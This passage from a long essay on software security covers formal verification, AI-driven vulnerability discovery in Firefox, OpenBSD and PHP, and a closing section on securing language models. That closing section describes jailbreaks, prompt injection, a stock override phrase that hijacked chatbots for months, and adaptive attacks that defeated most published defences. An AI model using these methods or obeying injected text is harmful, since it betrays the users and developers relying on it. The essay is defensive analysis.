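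To find these attacks, someone has to compare the model with the circuit line by line and notice where they differ, which doesn't require a new idea like the one behind Spectre. The two research designs show that such differences can survive even in small systems whose designers cared enough about security to write proofs, though they can't show how common the differences are in commercial products. The designers can repair each difference by changing the circuit, or by correcting the model and proving the theorem again.

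### Verified software under attack

If proofs are worth having, verified software should resist skilled attackers better than ordinary software does. DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its software so that seL4 separated the flight functions from less trusted parts, such as the camera.

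DARPA then gave a team of professional attackers six weeks and full control of the camera's software. They could crash that software but could not escape its compartment or interfere with the flight. Real attackers would have had to break into the camera first, so in this respect the test was unusually hard on the defenders.

Six weeks is a short time, though. A team with a 10% chance of escaping in any six weeks would usually fail, so one failure cannot rule out a risk of that size. The comparison with earlier software is more persuasive, because the programme's attackers had taken over a small quadcopter running its original software with little trouble. The proof was valuable because the helicopter also carried a great deal of unverified code, and a much smaller verified kernel could contain the damage from it.

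Researchers have tested CompCert far more heavily. It is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

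Regehr and three colleagues at the University of Utah built a tool called Csmith to find errors in compilers. Csmith generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the resulting versions. If two versions gave different results, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. Over the three years to 2011, they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors to compiler developers, including the developers of the most widely used free compilers.

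In the other compilers, many of the errors were in the parts that rewrite a program to make it faster. In CompCert, the proof covered those parts, and the researchers found no such errors there, although they spent about six years of processor time testing it for wrong code. The errors they did find in CompCert were outside the proof. Some were in an unverified part that read the source code. In another case, CompCert put the number −44,432 in an instruction that only has room for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, because the model of the processor had left out that limit.

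Böhme describes another weak point that Kang and colleagues found later. An axiom in CompCert's proof did not hold on real machines, and they could use it to make a compiled program compute an unexpected result. Random testing had not exposed this. It is a good way to estimate how often a compiler fails in ordinary use, but it doesn't imitate an attacker who has read the proof and is looking for a false axiom.

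Both tests suggest that the flaws remaining after a proof are in the parts of the system it doesn't cover. This helps if those parts are few and small, because people then know where to look.

### Proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks

Proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, or about two lines of code per person per working day. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that AI has changed this. The team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

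They started from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test is a small program that passes generated inputs to some part of a library, in search of one that causes a crash. The team turned each test into a theorem of this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so there are far too many to try. A proof covers all of them at once, as the three-line proof about the repaired loop covered names of every length.

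EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorem for 239 test programs. "Exits normally" excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (assertions are checks that programmers write into their own code). The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processor designs. They assume that the program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. They don't cover functions that the test programs never call.

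The proofs also do not show that a library gives the right answers, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the theorem. The comparison with seL4 therefore favors Claude, because proving that a program never crashes is much easier than proving that it always follows a full specification.

The saving is still very large. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people Anthropic lists as authors had worked full-time for six weeks, they would have spent less than two person-years on 123 libraries, instead of one kernel. This estimate leaves out the cost of computing and any tools they had built beforehand.

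Trying to prove a false theorem about a program is also a good way to find bugs, because the proof gets stuck where the program can go wrong. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the XML data format. In such cases the theorem is true only of the repaired version, so people running the old one are no safer until they update.

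Nobody will read these proofs, which OpenNET puts at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines, but 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million, much closer to OpenNET's figure. The length doesn't make the theorems less certain, because Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker with a small core that examines every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for AI models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

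Other teams are removing some of the remaining limits. RISC-V is much less common than x86, the family of processors in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports what its developers believe is the first published proof about a complete Linux program for x86. Like Anthropic's, the proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't have to assume a correct compiler. It does need an accurate model of x86, which is harder to provide than one of RISC-V. Böhme mentions that Domas searched the instructions that x86 chips actually carry out and found some that were previously unknown.

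### Asking AI to repair and prove whole systems

If proofs become easy to produce, defenders might stop patching vulnerabilities one at a time. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may come to depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent. Galois sells formal verification, so it would benefit from this change, but the results from October 2026 make the suggestion much more credible than it was a few years ago.

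The most ambitious version gives an AI system a proof checker and the code of a whole computer system, and asks it to prove that attackers cannot breach the system. If that claim is false, the AI repairs the code, changing what the system does as little as possible. It continues until the checker accepts a proof.

The theorem needs a stated attacker, for instance somebody who can send any data over the network but cannot touch the machine. It also needs a definition of a breach. Since it is very hard to define every kind of breach, the proposal uses a stand-in. Let D be something that the system never does in normal use but that anyone in control of it could make it do, such as wiping the disk. The argument then runs:

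1. An attacker who controlled the system could make it do D.
2. No data from the network can make the system do D.
3. So no attacker on the network can control the system.

The AI only has to prove the second step. This covers attacks that nobody has thought of, because a successful attack by any method would make D possible.

But the repairs can make the first step false. The easiest way to stop the system from wiping its disk may be to take away its permission to do so. An intruder could then control everything else, and the second step would still be true. The stand-in also misses attackers who want less than full control, such as someone who only wants to read one customer's records. Several different stand-ins would help, but a person would have to check that the AI had not just disabled each of them.

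More generally, the objection is that the statement of the theorem becomes the weak point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny asked a Claude model to describe a piece of Anthropic's own software in a formal language, and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the repairs but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus also work for a verification company, whose customers would still have to pay people to do this work, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

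Mathematics offers a measurement of how often a formal statement is wrong. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. This happened even though the intended theorem in mathematics is usually short and written down in advance. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and thousands of mathematicians can check that a formal version matches it. A specification for an operating system is far longer, and few people have any reason to read it.

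Formal proofs and specifications are also hard to understand. Böhme reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures about it. Böhme also cites a study by Greenman and colleagues, which found that researchers and learners made many errors when translating between English and a common formal language for describing how programs behave over time.

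Richard Lipton, who wrote about the Cloudflare leak, had raised a related worry decades earlier with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because others read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would do this for proofs about programs. Proof checkers have largely resolved this worry for proofs, but it still applies to specifications, because no checker can compare a specification with what people want.

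People can at least test a specification. OpenNET describes a second experiment in Anthropic's project, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This worked because a standard interpreter already existed, whereas a new access rule can be compared only with the owner's wishes.

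Developers can also start where the statement to be proved is simple and many people benefit. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and suggests other measures for organisations that need protection sooner. Compression libraries are a natural choice, because decompressing a file should give back the original. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents have built and proved a version of zlib, one of the most common compression libraries.

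### Attacks that a proof excludes, and attacks that it leaves open

If an attack can succeed only by making the software do what the theorem forbids while the proof's assumptions hold, the proof rules it out permanently, however clever the attacker is. The table applies this test to past attacks.

| Attack | Could a proof exclude it? | What the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's oversized key, 2002 | Yes | No input makes the program write outside a buffer |
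| Heartbleed, 2014 | Yes | No input makes the program read outside the message |
| Cohen's virus, 1984 | Yes, with a different policy | Less trusted programs cannot change more trusted ones |
| OpenSSH's overlong password, 2026 | Yes, but not by a proof about OpenSSH alone | The login program together with the library it relies on |
| Spectre, 2018 | Only with a more detailed model | The processor's cache, its predictions and the time each step takes |
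| Zenbleed, 2023 | Not by a proof about software | The design of the processor |
| Logging in with a stolen password | No | Nothing in the software has gone wrong |

The first two rows are the basic defects Dai complained about, and the theorems that exclude them are easy to state. Anthropic has already proved theorems of this kind. Cohen's virus is harder to exclude because somebody first has to choose a policy strict enough to stop it. Newstrom's argument still applies to Spectre, because designers before 2018 did not know which theorem they needed.

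The OpenSSH flaw shows how a proof of security can stop applying when software changes. Suppose somebody had proved in 2011 that OpenSSH lets nobody into an account whose stored password is a star, assuming that the password-scrambling function never returns a star. That assumption was true of musl, the library in question, until its developers changed the function in 2012. The proof would still have been valid, but it would no longer have described the systems people were running. Cryptographic proofs face the same risk on a larger scale, since many of them assume that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could.

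New versions of the program raise the same problem, which was Newstrom's second point in 2002. When producing two lines of verified code took a working day, every new feature was a reason to give up on the proof. If AI can redo the proof for a new version within hours, developers could refuse to release any version without a valid proof, and the speed of change would matter much less. They would still have to reread the specification whenever new features called for a new rule.

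## Whether a program's defects can all be found

Few programs come with a proof, so most developers look for defects one at a time and repair what they find. In 2002 both Dai and Newstrom expected this to go on forever. But in April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all.

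### Why Mozilla expects to run out of flaws

Mozilla had been using AI models to search Firefox for flaws since February. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first went through nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security flaws and fixed them in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public, and fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

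The figure of 271 counts individual defects. Mozilla's official advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries because Mozilla grouped many defects together, so comparing 271 with other companies' published counts of catalogue entries would be misleading. It is still a very large number for a program that specialists have attacked and defended for two decades. According to Mozilla, a single such flaw would have been a red alert in 2025.

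Mozilla's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Until recently, only an expert reading the code could find certain flaws. Automatic tools such as fuzzers missed them.
2. This favoured attackers, who need only one flaw and can spend months of expert time looking for it. Defenders could not afford to do that for every part of the program.
3. Mythos Preview finds every category of flaw that human experts find, and does it cheaply.
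4. People designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, so its flaws should not be beyond human understanding.
5. Defenders can therefore find them all.

If a program and its security rules stay the same, its defects are trivially finite, because a program of finite length has room for only finitely many mistakes. The more interesting claim is that defenders can find all the defects while the program and rules keep changing. Mozilla acknowledges that when defects become easier to find, they become easier for attackers to find too, so its conclusion depends on defenders searching first and repairing what they find. On the fourth step, Mozilla also warns that programs may become too complicated for people to understand if AI writes more of the code.

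### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own searches. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported a flaw and demonstrated it, or said it had found none.

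To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, Carlini and colleagues started many copies of the model and pointed each at a different file. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A file of fixed constants would get a 1, and one that reads data from the internet would get a 5. A final copy of the model threw out reports that were correct but unimportant.

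A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, cost about $10,000. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but produced a working exploit from them only twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times. Anthropic employees with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Attacks became much cheaper that month for anyone with access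 to the model, which matters if security depends on what an attack costs.

### A 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD

The most critical flaw that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years. It let a stranger crash the machine over the network.

When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported reports with gaps in them, such as "1 to 10 and 15 to 20". The sender keeps a list of the gaps (here, only 11 to 14) and shortens or deletes them as more reports come in.

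OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but did not check the start. This was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code that added a new gap to the end of the list would fail if the program had just deleted the list's only gap. This also seemed harmless, because it required a range whose start came both before the existing gap and after everything the receiver had previously reported, which is impossible with ordinary numbers.

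But the byte numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Suppose we decide which of two hours is earlier by going the shorter way round the clock. Then 11 is earlier than 2, as it should be. The rule also makes 8 earlier than 1, because the shorter way from 8 to 1 is forwards, and 3 earlier than 8 for the same reason. So 8 is both before 1 and after 3, even though 1 is earlier than 3. The rule works only for hours that are close together.

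OpenBSD compared byte numbers in much the same way. Genuine numbers are always close together, but the program did not check the start of the range, so an attacker could supply a number far from the others. The program then deleted the only gap, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

The flaw combined three basic mistakes: a missing check, arithmetic that wraps around, and the use of an address that no longer points to anything. The combination was subtle because the mistakes mattered only when all three occurred together. Christey's tests support the same conclusion. Many developers have made these mistakes and many books describe them, but the flaw was not obvious, a standard attack would not have triggered it, and nobody would have found it in five minutes. Under the NCSC's method, the flaw is unforgivable because input validation, which the method counts as easy,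 would have prevented it.

The flaw did not involve a new kind of attack, since everybody already agreed that a message from a stranger should not crash an operating system. It therefore supports Dai's view that old kinds of mistake persist in software whose developers care about security, though it was far from one of "the simplest holes". It also counts against relying on a long record of scrutiny, since 27 years of scrutiny had not exposed it.

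FFmpeg had a similar history. Its developers used a special number to mean "this part of the picture has no owner", but a real part of an unusual picture could get the same number. The star in the OpenSSH login flaw also had two meanings. The FFmpeg mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers had fed FFmpeg millions of videos without exposing it.

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor. The flaw, in an unsafe operation, let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory. The model could use the flaw to crash the host but could not build an exploit that took control of it.

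### Will AI find kinds of flaw that nobody has conceived?

Some commentators expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of vulnerabilities, beyond our present understanding. Mozilla disagrees and says an elite human researcher could have found every one of its flaws. The vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are also of known kinds. The Next Web reports that the most dangerous flaws in Firefox 150 included use after free, which has been common in browsers for two decades.

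This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the searches focused on known kinds of defect. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that they sent to Mozilla described real bugs, but the tool only detects the kinds of error it was designed to detect. The same search in 2017 on a program vulnerable to Spectre would have given the tool nothing to confirm, because the program would have run correctly by its own rules. Anthropic had also withheld the details of almost all its finds in April, because developers had not yet fixed them.

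A search for new kinds of defect would have to start from the harm a defect can cause. For example, a model could compare two runs of a program with different secrets, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does, but people would still have to decide which differences an outsider can detect.

Mozilla's prediction is also about a narrower possibility than the one Newstrom had in mind. A flaw can be new to everybody and still be understandable to humans, as Spectre was. So Mozilla may be right that no flaw in Firefox is beyond human comprehension, and Newstrom may still be right that somebody will think of an attack no defender has considered. A browser's modular design doesn't help much if the leak is in the processor it runs on.

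### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search important software for defects before other people had similar models. But The Next Web reports that unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day of the announcement by guessing its web address at an outside supplier.

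By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it reported 23,019 flaws. The table shows what happened to those it rated high or critical.

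| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to developers | About 530 |
| Fixed by those developers | 75 |

90.6% of the checked flaws were real, and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the 6,202 include about 3,870 serious flaws, and developers had fixed about 2% of those. Anthropic sent some of the 530 to developers without checking them, because the developers preferred that. The Hacker News (2026) gives a total of 97 fixes, probably because it includes less serious flaws.

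Many of the reports were recent, and developers usually get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic also missed some fixes that developers made without announcing them. But it acknowledges a shortage of people to make the repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster because they didn't have to persuade volunteers in other organisations to prioritise the work. They used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

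Bruce Schneier, who had argued in 1999 that software grows more complex faster than people can repair it, was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that developers had fixed almost nothing and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The outside firms' checks and Mozilla's fixes answer part of this, though the backlog remains. Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports. Once they release a report, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April.

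### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

People argued about whether fixing flaws one by one is worthwhile long before AI could find flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs that this work was improving software. If a program has a limited stock of flaws and people keep removing them, the remaining ones should become harder to find. Rescorla could not rule out that people had kept finding flaws at the same rate for years, which would mean they had barely reduced the stock.

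In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) found signs that OpenBSD's vulnerabilities were being depleted. A larger data set the following year showed that the depletion began later and was slower than Ozment had first calculated. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code throughout this debate.

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether governments should fix the flaws they discover or keep them for spying, and argued that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. Each repair makes everyone safer if flaws are sparse, but makes little difference if they are plentiful, because an attacker can use another flaw instead. To Schneier, they seemed plentiful.

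Dan Geer, a security researcher, recommended that the American government buy the world's supply of vulnerabilities and have them fixed. This would make sense only if vulnerabilities were sparse, since nobody can buy an unlimited supply. Yet in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) warned his audience that people who wish for safety online will not get it. In *To Burn or Not to Burn*, Geer and Callas (2017) quoted a judgement by the research organisation RAND that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

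A little arithmetic shows why the number matters so much. Suppose a program has R flaws and an attacker has a probability a of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^R.

The table gives this probability for a program that starts with 500 flaws. One column is for an attacker with a 1% chance of finding each flaw, and the other is for an attacker with better tools and a 10% chance.

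| Flaws left | Attacker finds 1% | Attacker finds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 475 | 99.2% | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 22% | 93% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the first 25 of 500 flaws barely reduces either attacker's chance of success, while fixing the last 25 makes the program safe. Rescorla, Schneier and Mozilla could therefore all be right about different stages of fixing flaws. The table also shows that if better tools let the defender fix 95% of the flaws but make the attacker ten times better at finding them, the attacker's chance of success falls only from 99.3% to 93%.

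Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gives a third answer, that flaws may be sparse in programs such as Chrome and OpenSSL, where many people look for them, so repairs there do help. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly, so new flaws appear faster than people can remove them. The results of 2026 suggest that even the well-studied programs had more flaws left than this implies. The point about the total amount of code still seems right, because an attacker who wants to get into a company rather than a particular program can choose among hundreds of programs.

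### The 25 flaws that remain

The flaws the defender misses are usually harder for the attacker to find than the others, because the defender has already fixed the easy ones. The calculation assumed they were equally easy to find. Suppose again that the program starts with 500 flaws, the defender finds and fixes 475, and the attacker, searching the original version, finds 50. The attacker can still use only those of the 50 that the defender missed.

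| Share of the attacker's 50 that the defender also found | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% (no connection between the searches) | 2.5 on average |
| 80% | 10 |
| 50% (the lowest possible) | 25 |

The defender finds 95% of the flaws in every row, but the attacker ends up with anywhere from 0 to 25 flaws. The overlap between what the two find matters as much as the defender's success rate. An attacker who uses the same model in the same way should mostly find flaws the defender has already fixed, while one with a better model or an unusual speciality may find the rest.

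Rescorla's readers had noticed the importance of overlap in 2004. Thor Lancelot Simon said on a cryptography mailing list that in his long experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough. Schneier later argued in *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities* that the overlap depends partly on how dense vulnerabilities are, and that people do not search at random. For instance, when somebody publishes a new technique, many researchers try it on the same programs.

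A search that finds no flaws may only have reached the limits of the tool. Mozilla's search with Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, and a team that judged by that search alone might have thought that few were left. A later search with Mythos Preview found 271, about twelve times as many. The searches may not have covered exactly the same code, and some of the 271 may have been new, but Mozilla described its AI search as a hunt for latent flaws, so most of them had probably been there all along.

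New code adds flaws too. Suppose each release of the program introduces 50 new flaws, and before each release the defender searches the whole program and finds 95% of what is there. If every search has a fresh chance of finding the old flaws, the number left after each release settles at

50 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 2.6.

But suppose a flaw that escapes one search escapes all of them, because the tool can't detect it. Then the original 25 remain and each release adds another 2.5, so the program has 75 after 20 releases. The defender finds 95% of new flaws in both cases, but here the program slowly gets worse instead of becoming nearly clean. Heavier use of AI to write code could raise the number of new flaws per release above 50, though developers can lower it by using a memory-safe language for new code.

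So Mozilla should care more about whether different searches keep missing the same flaws than about how many flaws a model finds. It has reason to use several models, along with human experts and fuzzing, even if one of them finds far more than the others.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can produce patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can send updates directly to its browser's users. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, was a much harder test of that condition.

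On 21 October PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both arose when a request ended in an error at the wrong moment. In one, PHP could reach its memory limit while building internal data, leave the data half finished, and later treat it as complete. In the other, an error could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

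PHP is written in C. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the code behind the first flaw responded to a lack of memory by jumping straight out of whatever function had asked for more. The jump could leave behind a new record that the function had stored but not yet given an address. The code that later cleaned up would treat the record as finished and use whatever data was already in that memory as the address.

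Both flaws are memory-safety defects, and the second is use after free. They were subtle because they depended on an error arriving at a precise moment, and no single missing check caused them. Every function in PHP that requested memory had to be safe to interrupt at that point, and programmers could not ensure this across the whole program. The fix, which changed 390 files, removed the jump so that functions now finish their work before PHP reports the error. Daubois notes that the standard versions of Go and Rust avoid the problem by stopping the whole program when memory runs out.

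The delay was partly a failure of organisation. A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024 while repairing something else, but nobody could show how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, and worked by consensus, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people handling reports as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and mid-October they published 15 vulnerabilities and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

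On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI each independently reported a serious attack with this root cause. Two weeks later, another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to reach it. This is evidence that capable searchers find the same flaws, though Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so the two may have used similar tools. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but says the full impact became clear only with the later reports.

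High overlap helps defenders once they have released a fix, but until then it helps attackers, because somebody else is likely to find the flaw while the defenders are still working on it. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority on 11 August and released it 71 days later. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

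Details also leaked on 20 October, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that people running servers spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether they had installed it. Arghire reports that attack activity rose soon after the release, but Whittaker writes that the expected mass break-ins did not happen. The largest hosting companies had received the fix early, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Many smaller servers were still unpatched at the end of the month.

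*PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) describes a related flaw that the developers left for a routine release because it required such an unlikely combination of settings. In November they patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). A large repair made in a hurry can leave a hole open or create a new one, so a patch doesn't always reduce the number of flaws.

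As a test of patching speed, the episode went better than many people feared, but not well. A well-prepared group of companies avoided a disaster, but the fix took ten weeks of urgent work, and the developers had first noticed the problem two years earlier. By May, Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws in other open-source projects.

### How to tell whether Mozilla is right

As Herley's argument implies, nobody will ever observe that Firefox has no flaws left. But Mozilla's claim does have consequences that people can check.

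The simplest test is to keep a copy of Firefox 150 and have every important new model search it with the same budget. If Mozilla is right, the models should find fewer and fewer flaws that earlier ones missed, even as they improve. Another jump like the one from 22 flaws to 271 would count heavily against Mozilla's claim. If three or four much stronger models in a row found almost nothing new, that would be good evidence for it, at least for the kinds of flaw those models can recognise.

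Mozilla could also estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search the same version without sharing their results. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The second team has then found 24/40, or 60%, of the first team's flaws. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total, and the two teams together have missed four. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same difficult flaws, so they should use models from different companies and make their methods as different as possible.

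Real attacks provide a harsher test. Whenever attackers use a zero-day against Firefox, Mozilla can check how old the flaw is. If almost all of these flaws turn out to be in recent code, defenders are running out of old flaws to find and need to concentrate on the code they add. A flaw that was already in Firefox 150 and that every later search missed would refute the claim that defenders can find them all. If this happened only once every few years, Firefox would still be far safer than it was in 2025, but several cases a year would mean that attackers can find flaws that defenders can't.

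It would be more damaging to the view that a program's defects can all be found if somebody discovered that old Firefox code lacked a protection nobody had known it needed. People should agree beforehand on what counts as a new kind of flaw, because it is easy to classify a strange flaw as a familiar one afterwards. A reasonable rule is that a flaw is new if no published requirement, followed correctly, would have prevented it. Spectre would have qualified in January 2018, but the flaws in OpenBSD and PHP would not. If AI models regularly found flaws that were new by this rule, the number of defects in a program would keep growing even if nobody changed its code.

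## How both arguments apply to securing AI systems

Companies now have to protect language models as well as software such as browsers. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and an AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email or a payment system. Language models have much less source code that people can read than a browser does, and far fewer rules that people can write down.

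Attackers can target an AI system in several ways. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in something the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, and the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction. Thieves and spies can also bypass the model and break into the developer's ordinary computers.

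### Why a language model is hard to specify

Engineers proved seL4 secure by comparing its code with a specification. They would struggle to do the same for a language model, because it is hard to write down either a specification of how it should behave or the code that determines how it does behave. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. The code that multiplies these numbers is the same whether the answer is harmless or harmful, so nobody can point to the line that makes a model refuse a request, the way one could point to the missing length check in OpenSSL.

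It is also hard to restrict the input. A program that reads pictures can reject a file that breaks the rules of the format, but any text is valid input to a language model, including slang and nonsense. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has 100,000 different tokens and accepts inputs up to a million tokens long, the number of possible full-length inputs has about five million digits.

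The rules for how a model should respond are vague. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a cryptography student or a thief might send this request, and the right response depends on facts that are not in the text. Engineers can still prove things about the software that runs a model, for instance that no input makes it write outside its memory, but such a proof does not rule out the model helping the thief.

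### Newstrom's argument, applied to models

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples, which can only include requests that somebody has thought of. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-days in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* They point out that developers mostly add refusal training after the model has learned everything else, and that a model can act on far more inputs than the training can cover. Newstrom's worry about techniques "outside everything the designers considered" seems to fit models better than it fitted login programs.

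Williams-King and colleagues report that one short stock phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. People openly used the phrase on social media, as a joke, to take control of automated accounts, so defenders could hardly have failed to foresee the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence by tuning and scaling up known general methods, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

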